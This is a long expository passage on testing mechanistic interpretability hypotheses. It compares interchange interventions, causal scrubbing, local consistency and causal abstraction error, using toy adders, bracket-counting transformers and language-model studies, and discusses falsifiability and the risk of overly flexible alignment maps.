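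Feucht and colleagues also did the reverse swap, copying the state from questions about months into a plain sum. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so on the circle hypothesis the model should be in the same state for both. Instead, the model distinguished the two and tended to give the number before wrapping. It gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers of 114 where 14 was expected, and it never answered with a month. Even on questions about months that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", this swap produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. On such questions, the model often seems to add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month.

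They then traced the addition to 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in that feed-forward layer. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 fall into groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and none respond in cycles of 7 or 12. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two the model shifts towards neighbouring answers.

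The weekday results are a problem for the hypothesis. Sums copied out of weekday questions were four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues admit that this is messy and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. For weekdays, then, they fitted the numbering to the results, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The study also leaves open how the model turns 14 into February and whether other models do the same.

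### Swapping only what should not matter

An interchange intervention usually changes the high-level variable and checks for the predicted change in the output. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter instead makes only swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, makes as many of them as possible at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

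Their illustration is a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D combines them into "at least one is above 3". The third number and another component, C, supposedly don't matter. Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input. The hypothesis allows several swaps:

- A can use the first number from any input where it is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
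- A should ignore the second and third numbers, so it can get those from some other random input.
- B can use the second number from yet another input, as long as it is above 3.
- C can run on anything.

The result combines many inputs, and D should still indicate that at least one number is above 3. The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards. At each component that matters, it picks a random input that gives the corresponding high-level variable the same value as the reference does. For everything that supposedly doesn't matter, it picks any input.

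Causal scrubbing also splits shared paths. Suppose A feeds both B and C, which both feed D. In a normal run, B and C receive the same activation from A. Causal scrubbing gives each its own copy of A, computed on a different input. This turns the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own input, so it can mix more inputs than any ordinary swap can. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

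Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with activations from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this fits what researchers usually mean by "this part doesn't matter". They mean that the part's activations contain no information relevant to the task, and rarely that the network could do without the part altogether. An activation from a random input is typical of what the rest of the network receives, but is unrelated to the right answer.

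The main demonstration was a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" isn't. Redwood Research tested three claims about it:

1. Three attention heads determine the answer. Two of them check that there are equally many opening and closing brackets and that the string starts with an opening one. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.
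2. The first two heads get their information from a single position. An earlier head writes the overall share of opening brackets there, and the token itself shows whether the string starts correctly.
3. The third head gets its information from all positions, and at each one it depends on whether the nesting depth has gone wrong.

| Claims tested | Performance that survives |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
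| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

On this scale, 100% is the error of the intact network and 0% is the error when the labels are shuffled at random, so a score of 72% does not mean the network classified 72% of strings correctly. With all three claims included, a single run mixed as many as 51 inputs. The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific because more detailed claims permit more swaps. Redwood Research concluded that its account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several places.

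The simple two-head account given earlier for induction heads, which continue A B C A B with C, did worse under this method. It preserved only 35% of performance on text where such repetition helps, a shortfall whose size ablations had not shown. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by revising the account to let the head compare three tokens in a row instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case.

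Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. One of its developers later wrote that it is fiddly to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He considered the negative results its main contribution, since they helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another contributor replied that the method had worked decently on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, for which the accepted explanation held up quite well.

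### Hypotheses that one test accepts and another rejects

IIA and causal scrubbing compare only outputs. A third test, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step separately. It uses a learned, explicit map τ from activations to the value of each high-level variable. For every variable, it checks that running the network's next step and then applying τ gives the same value as applying τ and then running the algorithm's next step. τ is fixed only at the output, where it must leave values unchanged.

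Each of these tests accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Adders are enough to show how.

**An invented step.** The three-unit adder from the start has a unit A that computes x + y, but A's output weight is zero. Suppose someone claims that A computes the product x × y and that the final answer doesn't depend on it. Swapping A never changes the network's output, and swapping the product never changes the algorithm's, so IIA is 100%. Causal scrubbing also accepts the claim, because changing A cannot hurt performance. The local test rejects it because no map takes A to the product: on the inputs (2, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 0), A is 5 both times, but the products are 6 and 4.

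Take the adder with h1 = x + y and h2 = z, and suppose someone claims that h1 and h2 each hold all three numbers and that the output is the sum of the three in h1. Causal scrubbing may replace an activation only with one from an input where the variable has the same value. The only input that shares all three numbers with (1, 2, 3) is (1, 2, 3) itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the claim scores 100%. An interchange intervention refutes the claim. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping h1 should give 15, but the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The local test also rejects the claim, since h1 = 3 does not determine x and y.

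Suppose two units each compute x + y + z and the network outputs their average, but the explanation mentions only one of them. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the mentioned unit's base value with its source value should give 15 according to the explanation, but the network outputs (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5. Causal scrubbing also rejects the explanation, because it fills the unmentioned unit with a value from a random input. The local test can accept it, because the two units always agree in ordinary runs and the explanation therefore gets every step right.

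| Hypothesis | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented step that doesn't affect the output | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Every part holds the whole input | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| One of two identical copies is missing | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The second row shows why a causal scrubbing score means little by itself. The score measures how much performance remains after the swaps, so we also need to know how much the swaps could have reduced it. The bracket network's score of 72%, with 51 inputs mixed together, is far better evidence than a score of 100% from a test with no swaps.

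The full definition of causal abstraction is stricter than IIA because it compares every high-level variable after every intervention, and it would reject all three hypotheses. But we may not always want the strictest test. If we only care what a network does on ordinary inputs, an explanation may not have to mention a second copy that always agrees with the first. The tests also treat accumulated errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a chaotic double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and an explanation is identical except that it uses 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test finds only small errors. Over a long run, though, these errors grow until the two outputs are unrelated, and IIA or causal scrubbing would count the explanation as a complete failure.

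The result of a test can also depend on how many variables are swapped at a time. Suppose three identical units decide the answer by majority vote, and someone claims that none of them has any effect. Swapping one unit leaves the majority unchanged, so the claim passes every test that swaps only one, but it fails when two are swapped. The first versions of IIA, including the one in the BERT study, changed one variable at a time, but later versions of all three tests allow several.

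Researchers who compare these methods disagree about what is essential to causal scrubbing. Some see its ban on swaps that change a high-level variable as a defining feature, and think the method is stricter than its rivals only in splitting shared paths. Defenders of the method reply that the ban is incidental, and that nobody has got around to writing up a version without it. They think splitting paths mainly lets researchers state a richer hypothesis, for instance that a head matters to one later head and to nothing else. For them, the important feature is that causal scrubbing specifies which swaps to make, by preserving the normal distribution of inputs to each component, while other methods leave the choice open.

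They also encourage people to rewrite the network before testing it, for example by splitting a head's output into a part that matters and an error term, because there is no reason to think that heads are the natural unit. The other side accepts some rewriting but worries that if any rewriting that preserves the outputs is allowed, a hypothesis may no longer precisely describe the computation in the original network. I find this the more serious of the two disagreements, because it is harder to repair a hypothesis about the wrong object than to lift a ban on certain swaps.

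### Explanations known to be wrong

One way to choose between tests is to try them on explanations already known to be right or wrong. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark for this in 2026 from ten simulated systems. They include a gas, a predator-prey population, a gene network, a transformer compiled with Tracr, and the MOS 6502, the chip that the tools of neuroscience had failed to explain. Each system comes with an accepted high-level explanation, a map between the two levels, and altered versions in which the explanation is wrong.

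They compared more than thirty scores. Some measure only whether the explanation predicts the system's outputs, some measure whether a probe can find the explanation's variables, and others measure how well the explanation predicts the effects of interventions. Only some of the scores based on causal abstraction reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, and none of the other scores did.

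The best measure was a new one, the causal abstraction error (CAE). To compute it, the experimenter sets one or more high-level variables to random values, sets the low-level system to a matching state, runs both, translates the low-level result and measures the distance between the two. CAE is the average distance over many such interventions. Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it sometimes also overwrites the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if the explanation is right to leave them out.

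Six small experiments show where the scores differ. Each pairs a correct explanation with a wrong one that is hard to distinguish by observation alone. A score passes if it reliably separates the two over 100 runs.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE, left-out variables undisturbed | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A left-out variable affects the output | misses | misses | detects |
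| 2. A left-out backup path can switch the output on | misses | misses | detects |
| 3. An intermediate value is wrong, and a later step compensates | misses | detects | detects |
| 4. A by-product is presented as a cause of the output | detects | detects | detects |
| 5. The rule is wrong for a state that never normally occurs | detects | detects | detects |
| 6. A real intermediate cause is treated as a by-product | misses | detects | detects |

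The backup path in experiment 2 shows why it matters to disturb the variables that an explanation leaves out. According to the explanation, x sets m and m sets the output y. In the real system, y is also 1 whenever exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is 1. This path is normally inactive, so the explanation appears correct, and no intervention on x or m will expose the path. But if the experimenter sets a to 1 and keeps b and m at 0, y becomes 1 where the explanation predicts 0. Setting both a and b to 1 would not activate the path, so the experimenter has to disturb them independently.

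In experiment 3, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Both output 2x + 3, and they also agree after every interchange intervention, because each takes its own value of m from the source. CAE detects the mismatch by setting m to the same number in both. With m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. It is debatable whether IIA's result is a mistake, because the explanation becomes exactly right if we multiply the system's m by 1.5 before comparing. The explanation is wrong only under the benchmark's particular map between the two versions of m, and IIA does not require a map.

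The IIA results for experiments 5 and 6 are harder to reconcile with the definition of IIA. In experiment 6, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y directly from x as 3x + 2. Swapping m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 makes the system output 5, while the explanation predicts 2, so an interchange intervention on m should detect the error. In experiment 5, ordinary source inputs never produce the state for which the rule is wrong, so IIA should miss the error. These two results probably depend on how the benchmark implements IIA, and I would not rely on them as evidence about the test in general.

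The evidence for disturbing left-out variables comes mostly from experiments 1 and 2. Only two of the ten larger systems, a logic circuit and the gene network, have left-out variables, so the two versions of CAE are effectively the same for the other eight. Méloux and colleagues also designed both the score and the failures it detects, and none of their systems is a trained neural network.

CAE overwrites left-out continuous variables with random noise, which would cause a problem in a trained network that Redwood Research had already identified. Overwriting most of a language model's activations with noise could easily ruin its output, even if those activations carry no information about the task. Noise tests whether the left-out parts have any effect at all. Replacing them with activations from other inputs tests whether they carry relevant information, which is what researchers care about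 for most claims about circuits.

CAE also takes the map between the levels as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a bad explanation pass by choosing a complicated enough map.

Their most widely useful result concerns how many interventions a test needs. They compiled transformers that rank the tokens in sequences of 2 to 15 tokens, and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions.

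Detecting an error on a fraction p of inputs generally takes on the order of 1/p interventions. The chance that n random interventions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. The number of interventions needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, though each run of a larger network takes more compute. On most of the benchmark systems 30 interventions were enough, but by this rule 30 interventions reliably detect only errors that affect at least about a tenth of cases. The 512 test pairs in the Llama study would probably reveal an error that affects one pair in 170.

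## What it takes to refute a mechanistic hypothesis

An experimental result counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis ruled it out. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would falsify it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* summarises his view. For mechanistic hypotheses, the results of interventions matter most, because rival algorithms can agree on every output. A mechanistic hypothesis is therefore falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible result of an intervention.

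### Claims that rule something out

Some hypotheses rule out much more than others. In the adder, for example, the inputs x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, h1 = x + y, h2 = z, and the output is h1 + h2. An experimenter copies h1 from a run on the source (4, 5, 6) into a run on the base (1, 2, 3).

| Claim | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "h1 is involved in the addition" | nothing definite |
| "The output depends on h1" | that changing h1 never changes the output |
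| "h1 carries x + y, and the network then adds z" | every output except 12 |

The sum of three digits can be anything from 0 to 27, so the last claim rules out 27 of 28 possible sums on this one swap. Popper thought a theory was better the bolder its predictions were, and by that standard the last claim is easily the best of the three. Causal scrubbing can't reject the claim that every part of a network holds the whole input, and "involved in the addition" is about as hard to refute.

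Researchers studying circuits asked for falsifiable claims early on. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described circuits in a vision network and proposed that interpretability borrow its standards from natural science. They argued that claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely, but that someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited. One of their circuits has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then feed into units that respond to both. Cutting the left pathway should weaken those units' response to left-facing heads much more than to right-facing ones. Olah and colleagues left weight-editing tests of this circuit to a later article.

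In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples, and that this had already led to some illusory progress. They wanted researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to real things inside the network, trace a chain of causes step by step, and be falsifiable. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, they take falsifiable to mean that the explanation yields testable predictions.

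Falsifiability is too weak a test for a mechanistic hypothesis. *Evaluating Explanations* gives the example of sorting a network's inputs into clusters and using each cluster to predict what the network will do. These predictions can fail, so the explanation is falsifiable, but it doesn't identify causes inside the network. A mechanistic hypothesis must also predict the effects of interventions.

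### What a failed test refutes

Even when a result contradicts a clear prediction, it isn't obvious what the experimenter has refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Newton's laws, which astronomers can't use on their own to predict what they will see in the night sky. They also need the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If a planet isn't where they predicted, they can infer that the laws or at least one of their assumptions about the planets is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

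A test of a mechanistic hypothesis has the same form. If the algorithm, the alignment map, the input set, the type of intervention and the pass mark are all right, the network will pass. It fails, so at least one of the five is wrong, and any of them can be at fault on its own:

| Part of the prediction | How it could cause the failure |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | The network computes x + y first, but the hypothesis has y + z |
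| Alignment map | x + y is in the direction h1 + h2, but the experimenter swaps h1 alone |
| Input set | It includes questions that the network gets wrong for an unrelated reason |
| Type of intervention | The experimenter sets a unit to zero that is never near zero in normal runs |
| Pass mark | The test demands 99%, but the network follows the algorithm on 95% of inputs |

The input set can affect a hypothesis's score. In the Llama study of months, for example, Feucht and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. If they had included the prompts it got wrong, an accurate account of how the model succeeds could have scored much lower.

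It isn't always possible to shift the blame. In the mixed adder, where h1 = (x + y) + z and h2 = (x + y) − z, a new alignment map rescued the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first. No map can do the same for the rival hypothesis that y + z is stored in these two units. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h1 = 6 and h2 = 0, but y + z is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so the units don't contain the information. (Very flexible maps can rescue a great many other false hypotheses.)

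Such clean refutations are rare in large networks, so it helps to change one part of the test at a time. An experimenter who suspects that the intervention is flawed can try it on a network compiled with Tracr, where the mechanism is known. If the correct explanation fails there too, the problem is probably the intervention.

### Two ways for a true hypothesis to fail

The intervention itself causes trouble in two well-known ways.

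When one component is ablated, others can compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues measured this in 2023 in the language model Chinchilla 7B as it recalled facts. For each layer, they compared how much the layer's output contributed to the model's answer with how much ablating the layer weakened that answer. Ablating some layers had little effect even though they contributed a lot. Compensation typically restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

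Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, and a researcher claims exactly that. Ablating the layer should lower the score by 2 points. If later layers make up for 70% of that drop, the score falls by only 0.6, and the claimed effect appears to be about three times too large. The 70% figure comes from a 2023 result for one model and one kind of task, so researchers can't simply correct other results by that amount. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off and so encourages backups, doesn't explain the compensation, because the model was trained without it.

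The other problem is that an intervention can create an activation unlike any that the network normally produces. Suppose an adder outputs h1 + h2 + u − 5, where u is an extra unit that equals 5 on every input. Then u carries no information about x, y or z. This claim fails a zero ablation, because setting u to zero makes every sum too low by 5. It passes when u is replaced with its value on another input, because the output doesn't change.

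Copying real activations isn't a complete solution, because values that are normal separately can be abnormal together. Suppose an adder has units h1 and h2 that both hold x + y, and a unit h3 that holds z. Two later units compute h1 − h2 and h2 − h1, with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is h1 + h3 plus those two units. On every ordinary input, the two later units are zero and the network outputs h1 + h3. Copying h1 alone from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) sets h1 to 9 but leaves h2 at 3, so the network outputs 9 + 3 + 6 = 18 instead of the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12. Copying h1 and h2 together gives 12.

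Whether this hypothesis was true depends on what it was meant to cover. "The network gets its answer by adding h1 and h3" holds on every ordinary run but fails when someone changes h1 alone. A researcher who means it to cover only ordinary runs should say so before the test, because a limit added afterwards will look like an excuse.

Leavitt and Morcos raise related concerns about ablating single units, including redundancy across units and the limits of removing a unit that was present throughout training.

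### Revisions that predict and revisions that rescue

The explanations "something else compensated" and "the activation was unnatural" are sometimes true, but a researcher could give either after any failure. Popper objected to saving a refuted theory by adding an assumption for that purpose. But Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who revised Popper's account, thought scientists could reasonably protect a central idea, which he called the hard core, by changing the assumptions around it. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers can keep Newton's laws and look for another body pulling on it.

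Lakatos judged the whole series of revisions to a theory. A series is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor didn't and rival theories wouldn't, and some of those predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing.

Researchers can therefore test such an excuse. If later layers compensated for an ablated one, holding those layers at their normal values during the ablation should make the score fall by about the full 2 points. If it still falls by only 0.6, compensation was not the reason for the small drop. Similarly, if a swap failed because h1 and h2 no longer matched, swapping both should work.

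The revision of the mixed adder also passes this test. Locating x + y in the direction h1 + h2 instead of in h1 explains the old failure and predicts the result of swapping that direction between any two inputs, including pairs nobody has tried. An amendment such as "the network adds x and y first, except with this base and this source" explains the same failure without making any new predictions.

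Revisions to a hypothesis often combine changes that add predictions with changes that make the test easier to pass. Redwood Research made both kinds of change to its account of induction heads. One change lets the head compare three tokens in a row, which makes a new prediction that the head should attend more strongly to an earlier match when the tokens before it match as well. Another lets more information through from the first layer. This permits fewer swaps, so it can raise the score even if nobody has learned anything new about the head. The higher score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

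*Evaluating Explanations* tries to turn this idea into a formula. Following the physicist David Deutsch, it calls an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose an explanation of the adder gives 99% probability to its predicted output on each swap and divides the other 1% equally among the remaining 27 sums. Each wrong prediction then costs log₂(0.99 ÷ (0.01/27)), or about 11.4 bits, compared with a right one. If it takes 20 bits to write down an exception, the exception isn't worth adding to fix one failure, but it is worth adding to fix two.

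The formula helps guard against long lists of exceptions, but it differs from Lakatos's test because it measures accuracy on the data the explanation was fitted to. An exception that covers two old failures therefore improves the score whether or not it predicts anything new. *Evaluating Explanations* treats success on new data as a separate virtue called fruitfulness. The formula and fruitfulness have to be used together.

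### Exact claims, graded claims and pass marks

One counterexample is enough to refute an exact claim. In the two-bit network with rotated axes, a single pair out of 16 refuted the hypothesis that h1 carries p. That result does not refute the graded claim that the hypothesis is right on at least 90% of pairs, and almost no result would refute the claim that it is "mostly" right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a maxim that we can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision, and add that we also have to say how to measure precision. They think the right level depends on the purpose. For example, a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than a rough attempt to steer a model's behaviour. If so, each graded claim needs its own pass mark.

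Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT partially realises the tree-shaped algorithm, but it is unclear how small its sets of successful examples would have had to be to refute this claim. The comparison with the older network helps somewhat, but a threshold stated beforehand would have helped more.

Choosing the measure and the threshold in advance matters because most hypotheses look good on some measure. The false hypothesis that the adder first computes y + z fails on most swaps, but its average error is only 4.6. An experimenter who sees both scores before choosing can report the average error, set the threshold at 5, and declare success. One who had already committed to requiring success on 90% of swaps would have to report a failure.

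A mark fixed in advance can still be a bad one. On the 16 pairs above, a network that always answered "no" would score 75%, so a pass mark of 70% would be worthless however early someone wrote it down. (Whether a sample is large enough to show that a network is above the mark is a matter for statistical tests.)

### A study with four pass marks

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks before analysing a small two-layer transformer. The network reads strings of three kinds of brackets and reports, at each position, which bracket it is reading, how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. McCann argues that a claim with a fixed mark can't quietly turn into a weaker one when it fails. These were the results for the main network:

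| What the test compares | Pass mark | Result | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs and the right answers (average error) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | yes |
| Its weights and those of the specification (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | no |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching components (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | no |
| Predicted and measured damage from ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | no |

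Changes to other parts of the plan made three of the tests impossible to fail. McCann had intended to write the algorithm as a program and compile it with Tracr, but instead used the trained network itself, with labels for what each part does, as the specification, so the network's weights were compared with themselves. McCann had also planned to predict the effects of patching with a gradient-based approximation, but across five networks its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the ablated value to the normal one. Mathematically, that sum equals the effect of the ablation, so the prediction and the measurement are the same quantity apart from rounding.

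McCann discloses all this and describes the three passes as sanity checks. The study also used 10 million samples instead of the planned 100 million, so it is odd that McCann calls a different change, to the training recipe, the project's "one deviation" from the plan.

The remaining test was a narrow failure. An error of 0.000174 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.98% each time, and passing requires 99.99%. All five main networks failed, with errors 1.7 to 4.4 times the limit. The difference hardly matters in practice, and the test measures only outputs. None of the four tests could have refuted the proposed mechanism in the main network.

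The tests were stronger when McCann used the main network to predict the other four. The largest weight differences were more than 260 times the limit, and the correlations for component effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann then proposed the study's main claim, that separately trained networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

This revision does make new predictions, and McCann tested some of them on nine separately trained copies of a larger language model, Pythia-70m. The tests used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent another network's activations as combinations of a few features and to reconstruct the activations from those features. An autoencoder trained on one network was worse than useless on most of another network's activations. After a rotation to align the two networks, it could account for 98–99%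 of the variation in the bracket networks and 85–99% in Pythia.

Those figures are less impressive given one of McCann's controls, in which random noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket network's activations scored 94–98%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well even when they contain none of the network's computation. Testing whether each feature responds to the same events in both networks is a more direct check. After rotation, the correlations between a feature's responses in the two networks were between 0.27 and 0.74 for the bracket networks, compared with at least 0.96 within one network, and between 0.25 and 0.44 for Pythia.

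The rotation hypothesis also doesn't explain one of the results that prompted it. Rotating a network's internal coordinates doesn't change how much damage an ablation does. If the bracket networks differed only by a rotation, and McCann had matched their attention heads correctly, the effects of ablating each component would have agreed almost perfectly. They didn't, so either the matching was wrong or the networks differ by more than a rotation.

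According to the abstract, the four-test framework validated the account, but the four pass marks never applied to the rotation claim. Because the pass marks were fixed, McCann did have to report failures that a vaguer study could have described as broad agreement. But a fixed pass mark is only one of the five parts of a prediction, and here the specification and the predictions changed until most of the tests could not fail.

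### Exploration before hypotheses

Researchers often have to explore a network before they have any hypothesis to test, so one could object that falsifiability is the wrong standard for this work. *Zoom In* makes a version of this argument by comparison with early microscopy. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was qualitative, but it was still one of the most important in biology. The article series that includes *Zoom In* carried a notice, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, calling its content "early stage exploratory research".

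Few people who ask for falsifiable claims would deny that research can begin without one. Leavitt and Morcos encourage researchers to start from intuition, and Lakatos thought scientists could work on a promising idea for some time before they had a testable version of it. *Evaluating Explanations* also accepts that sciences begin with observation, though it warns against "forever just cataloguing rocks".

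The objection is right that exploration comes before testing, and banning exploration would leave researchers with very little to test. But the objection doesn't apply to a claim about mechanism that someone presents as established. Jonas and Kording correctly observed that only Donkey Kong needed certain transistors, but it would have been wrong to conclude that any of these was "the Donkey Kong transistor". Olah and colleagues don't ask for an exemption from testing, since they defend circuits partly by arguing that claims about them are falsifiable.

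A hypothesis that came from exploration has to be tested on new data, because it was bound to fit the results that suggested it. Part of McCann's rotation claim still needs such a test. McCann predicts that the claim will also hold for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and describes the experiment as cheap, but doesn't say what score would count as a failure.

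## How much freedom the mapping may have

The mixed adder failed its test with one alignment map but passed perfectly with a new one. The new map only changed the direction from h1 to h1 + h2, and its predictions could have failed. But the theory allows any reversible map, and a complicated enough one can make almost any hypothesis pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

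### A map that rescues a false hypothesis

For example, suppose an adder sums three digits by computing h1 = x + y + 0.01x and h2 = z, then rounding h1 + h2 to the nearest whole number. The 0.01x term never changes the answer, but it makes the activations different for every input.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). Swapping h1 makes the network output 9.04 + 3, which rounds to 12. Hypothesis A, that the network adds x and y first, predicts 12. Hypothesis B, that it adds y and z first, predicts 14 + 1 = 15, so it fails. The following map rescues B:

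1. Give every input a code, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3). Replace h1 and h2 with two new coordinates, u1 and u2, that both hold the code. Say that u1 carries y + z, which anyone can work out from the code.
2. Swap u1. The coordinates are now (459, 123), which no input produces, because the two codes always match in an ordinary run.
3. Translate this pair back into activations. Since the network never produces the pair, we can choose any activations we like. B predicts 15, so choose h1 = 7.5 and h2 = 7.5.
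4. Do the same for the other 998,999 ordered pairs of different inputs, with new activations each time so that the map stays reversible.

B now has an IIA of 100% because we worked out its predictions in advance and wrote them into the map. The network only adds the two numbers it receives. A rotation of two units couldn't hold those predictions, because we can choose only its angle.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. It covers swaps of values that the network produces on some input or after an earlier swap, which are the ones researchers test in practice. Each of the five assumptions has a job:

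- **The inputs are countable**, meaning that one could list them, even if the list never ended. Text and digital images qualify. Activations are real numbers, of which there are uncountably many, so the map never runs out of codes or unused activations.
- **Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.** Otherwise no code could identify the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.
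- **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each answer the algorithm might give, some setting of the activations has to produce it. Large vocabularies can break this assumption in theory, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.
- **The algorithm fits inside the network.** There must be enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
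- **The network solves the task.** The map has no influence on a run without a swap, so the network has to get those right by itself.

No map could find y + z in the original mixed adder because different inputs can produce identical activations, which violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested 1.28 million random inputs on a small trained network and found no two that produced identical activations.

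### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them by gradient descent. They used DAS with rotations, the linear maps of the original method, and with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, which compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities again fell substantially by the third layer. With a non-linear map, it was nearly perfect at every layer. The earlier conclusion that the later layers had started to combine the equalities therefore depends on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

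The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm picks a name using one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size.

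These untrained models can't do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption. They can still score 100% because IIA is measured only on runs with a swap, and the activations produced by a swap between two different inputs depend on the map. Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task, but the IIA was lower than for the untrained versions of those models.

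| Network | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | high at first, much lower by layer 3 | nearly perfect at every layer |
| Equality network, random weights | lower than after training | over 80% |
| Pythia-410M, trained | close to perfect | perfect |
| Pythia-410M, random weights | low, like the model's own accuracy | perfect |

The linear maps gave much more believable results. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, and the linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. But the IIA was sometimes higher than the accuracy, so even a linear map may perform some of the computation itself.

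For the algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on its 1.28 million training examples, but exceeded 99% when it had only 1,000 to fit. The map was probably too small to store what the proof requires for so many inputs.

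### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work with DAS assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, and the distance along it gives the feature's value. The hypothesis is plausible partly because a layer starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a linear feature in one step.

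Some small networks are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that some stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each copy its own direction. Language models that represent months or days of the week as points on a circle are a less clear exception. A rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, so the circle is compatible with a looser version of the hypothesis that allows features to have several dimensions.

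Evidence that a network stores information non-linearly can also disappear when researchers look for a different variable. An early study of a small GPT trained on the board game Othello reported that the model represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by asking whether each square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of whether the piece was black or white.

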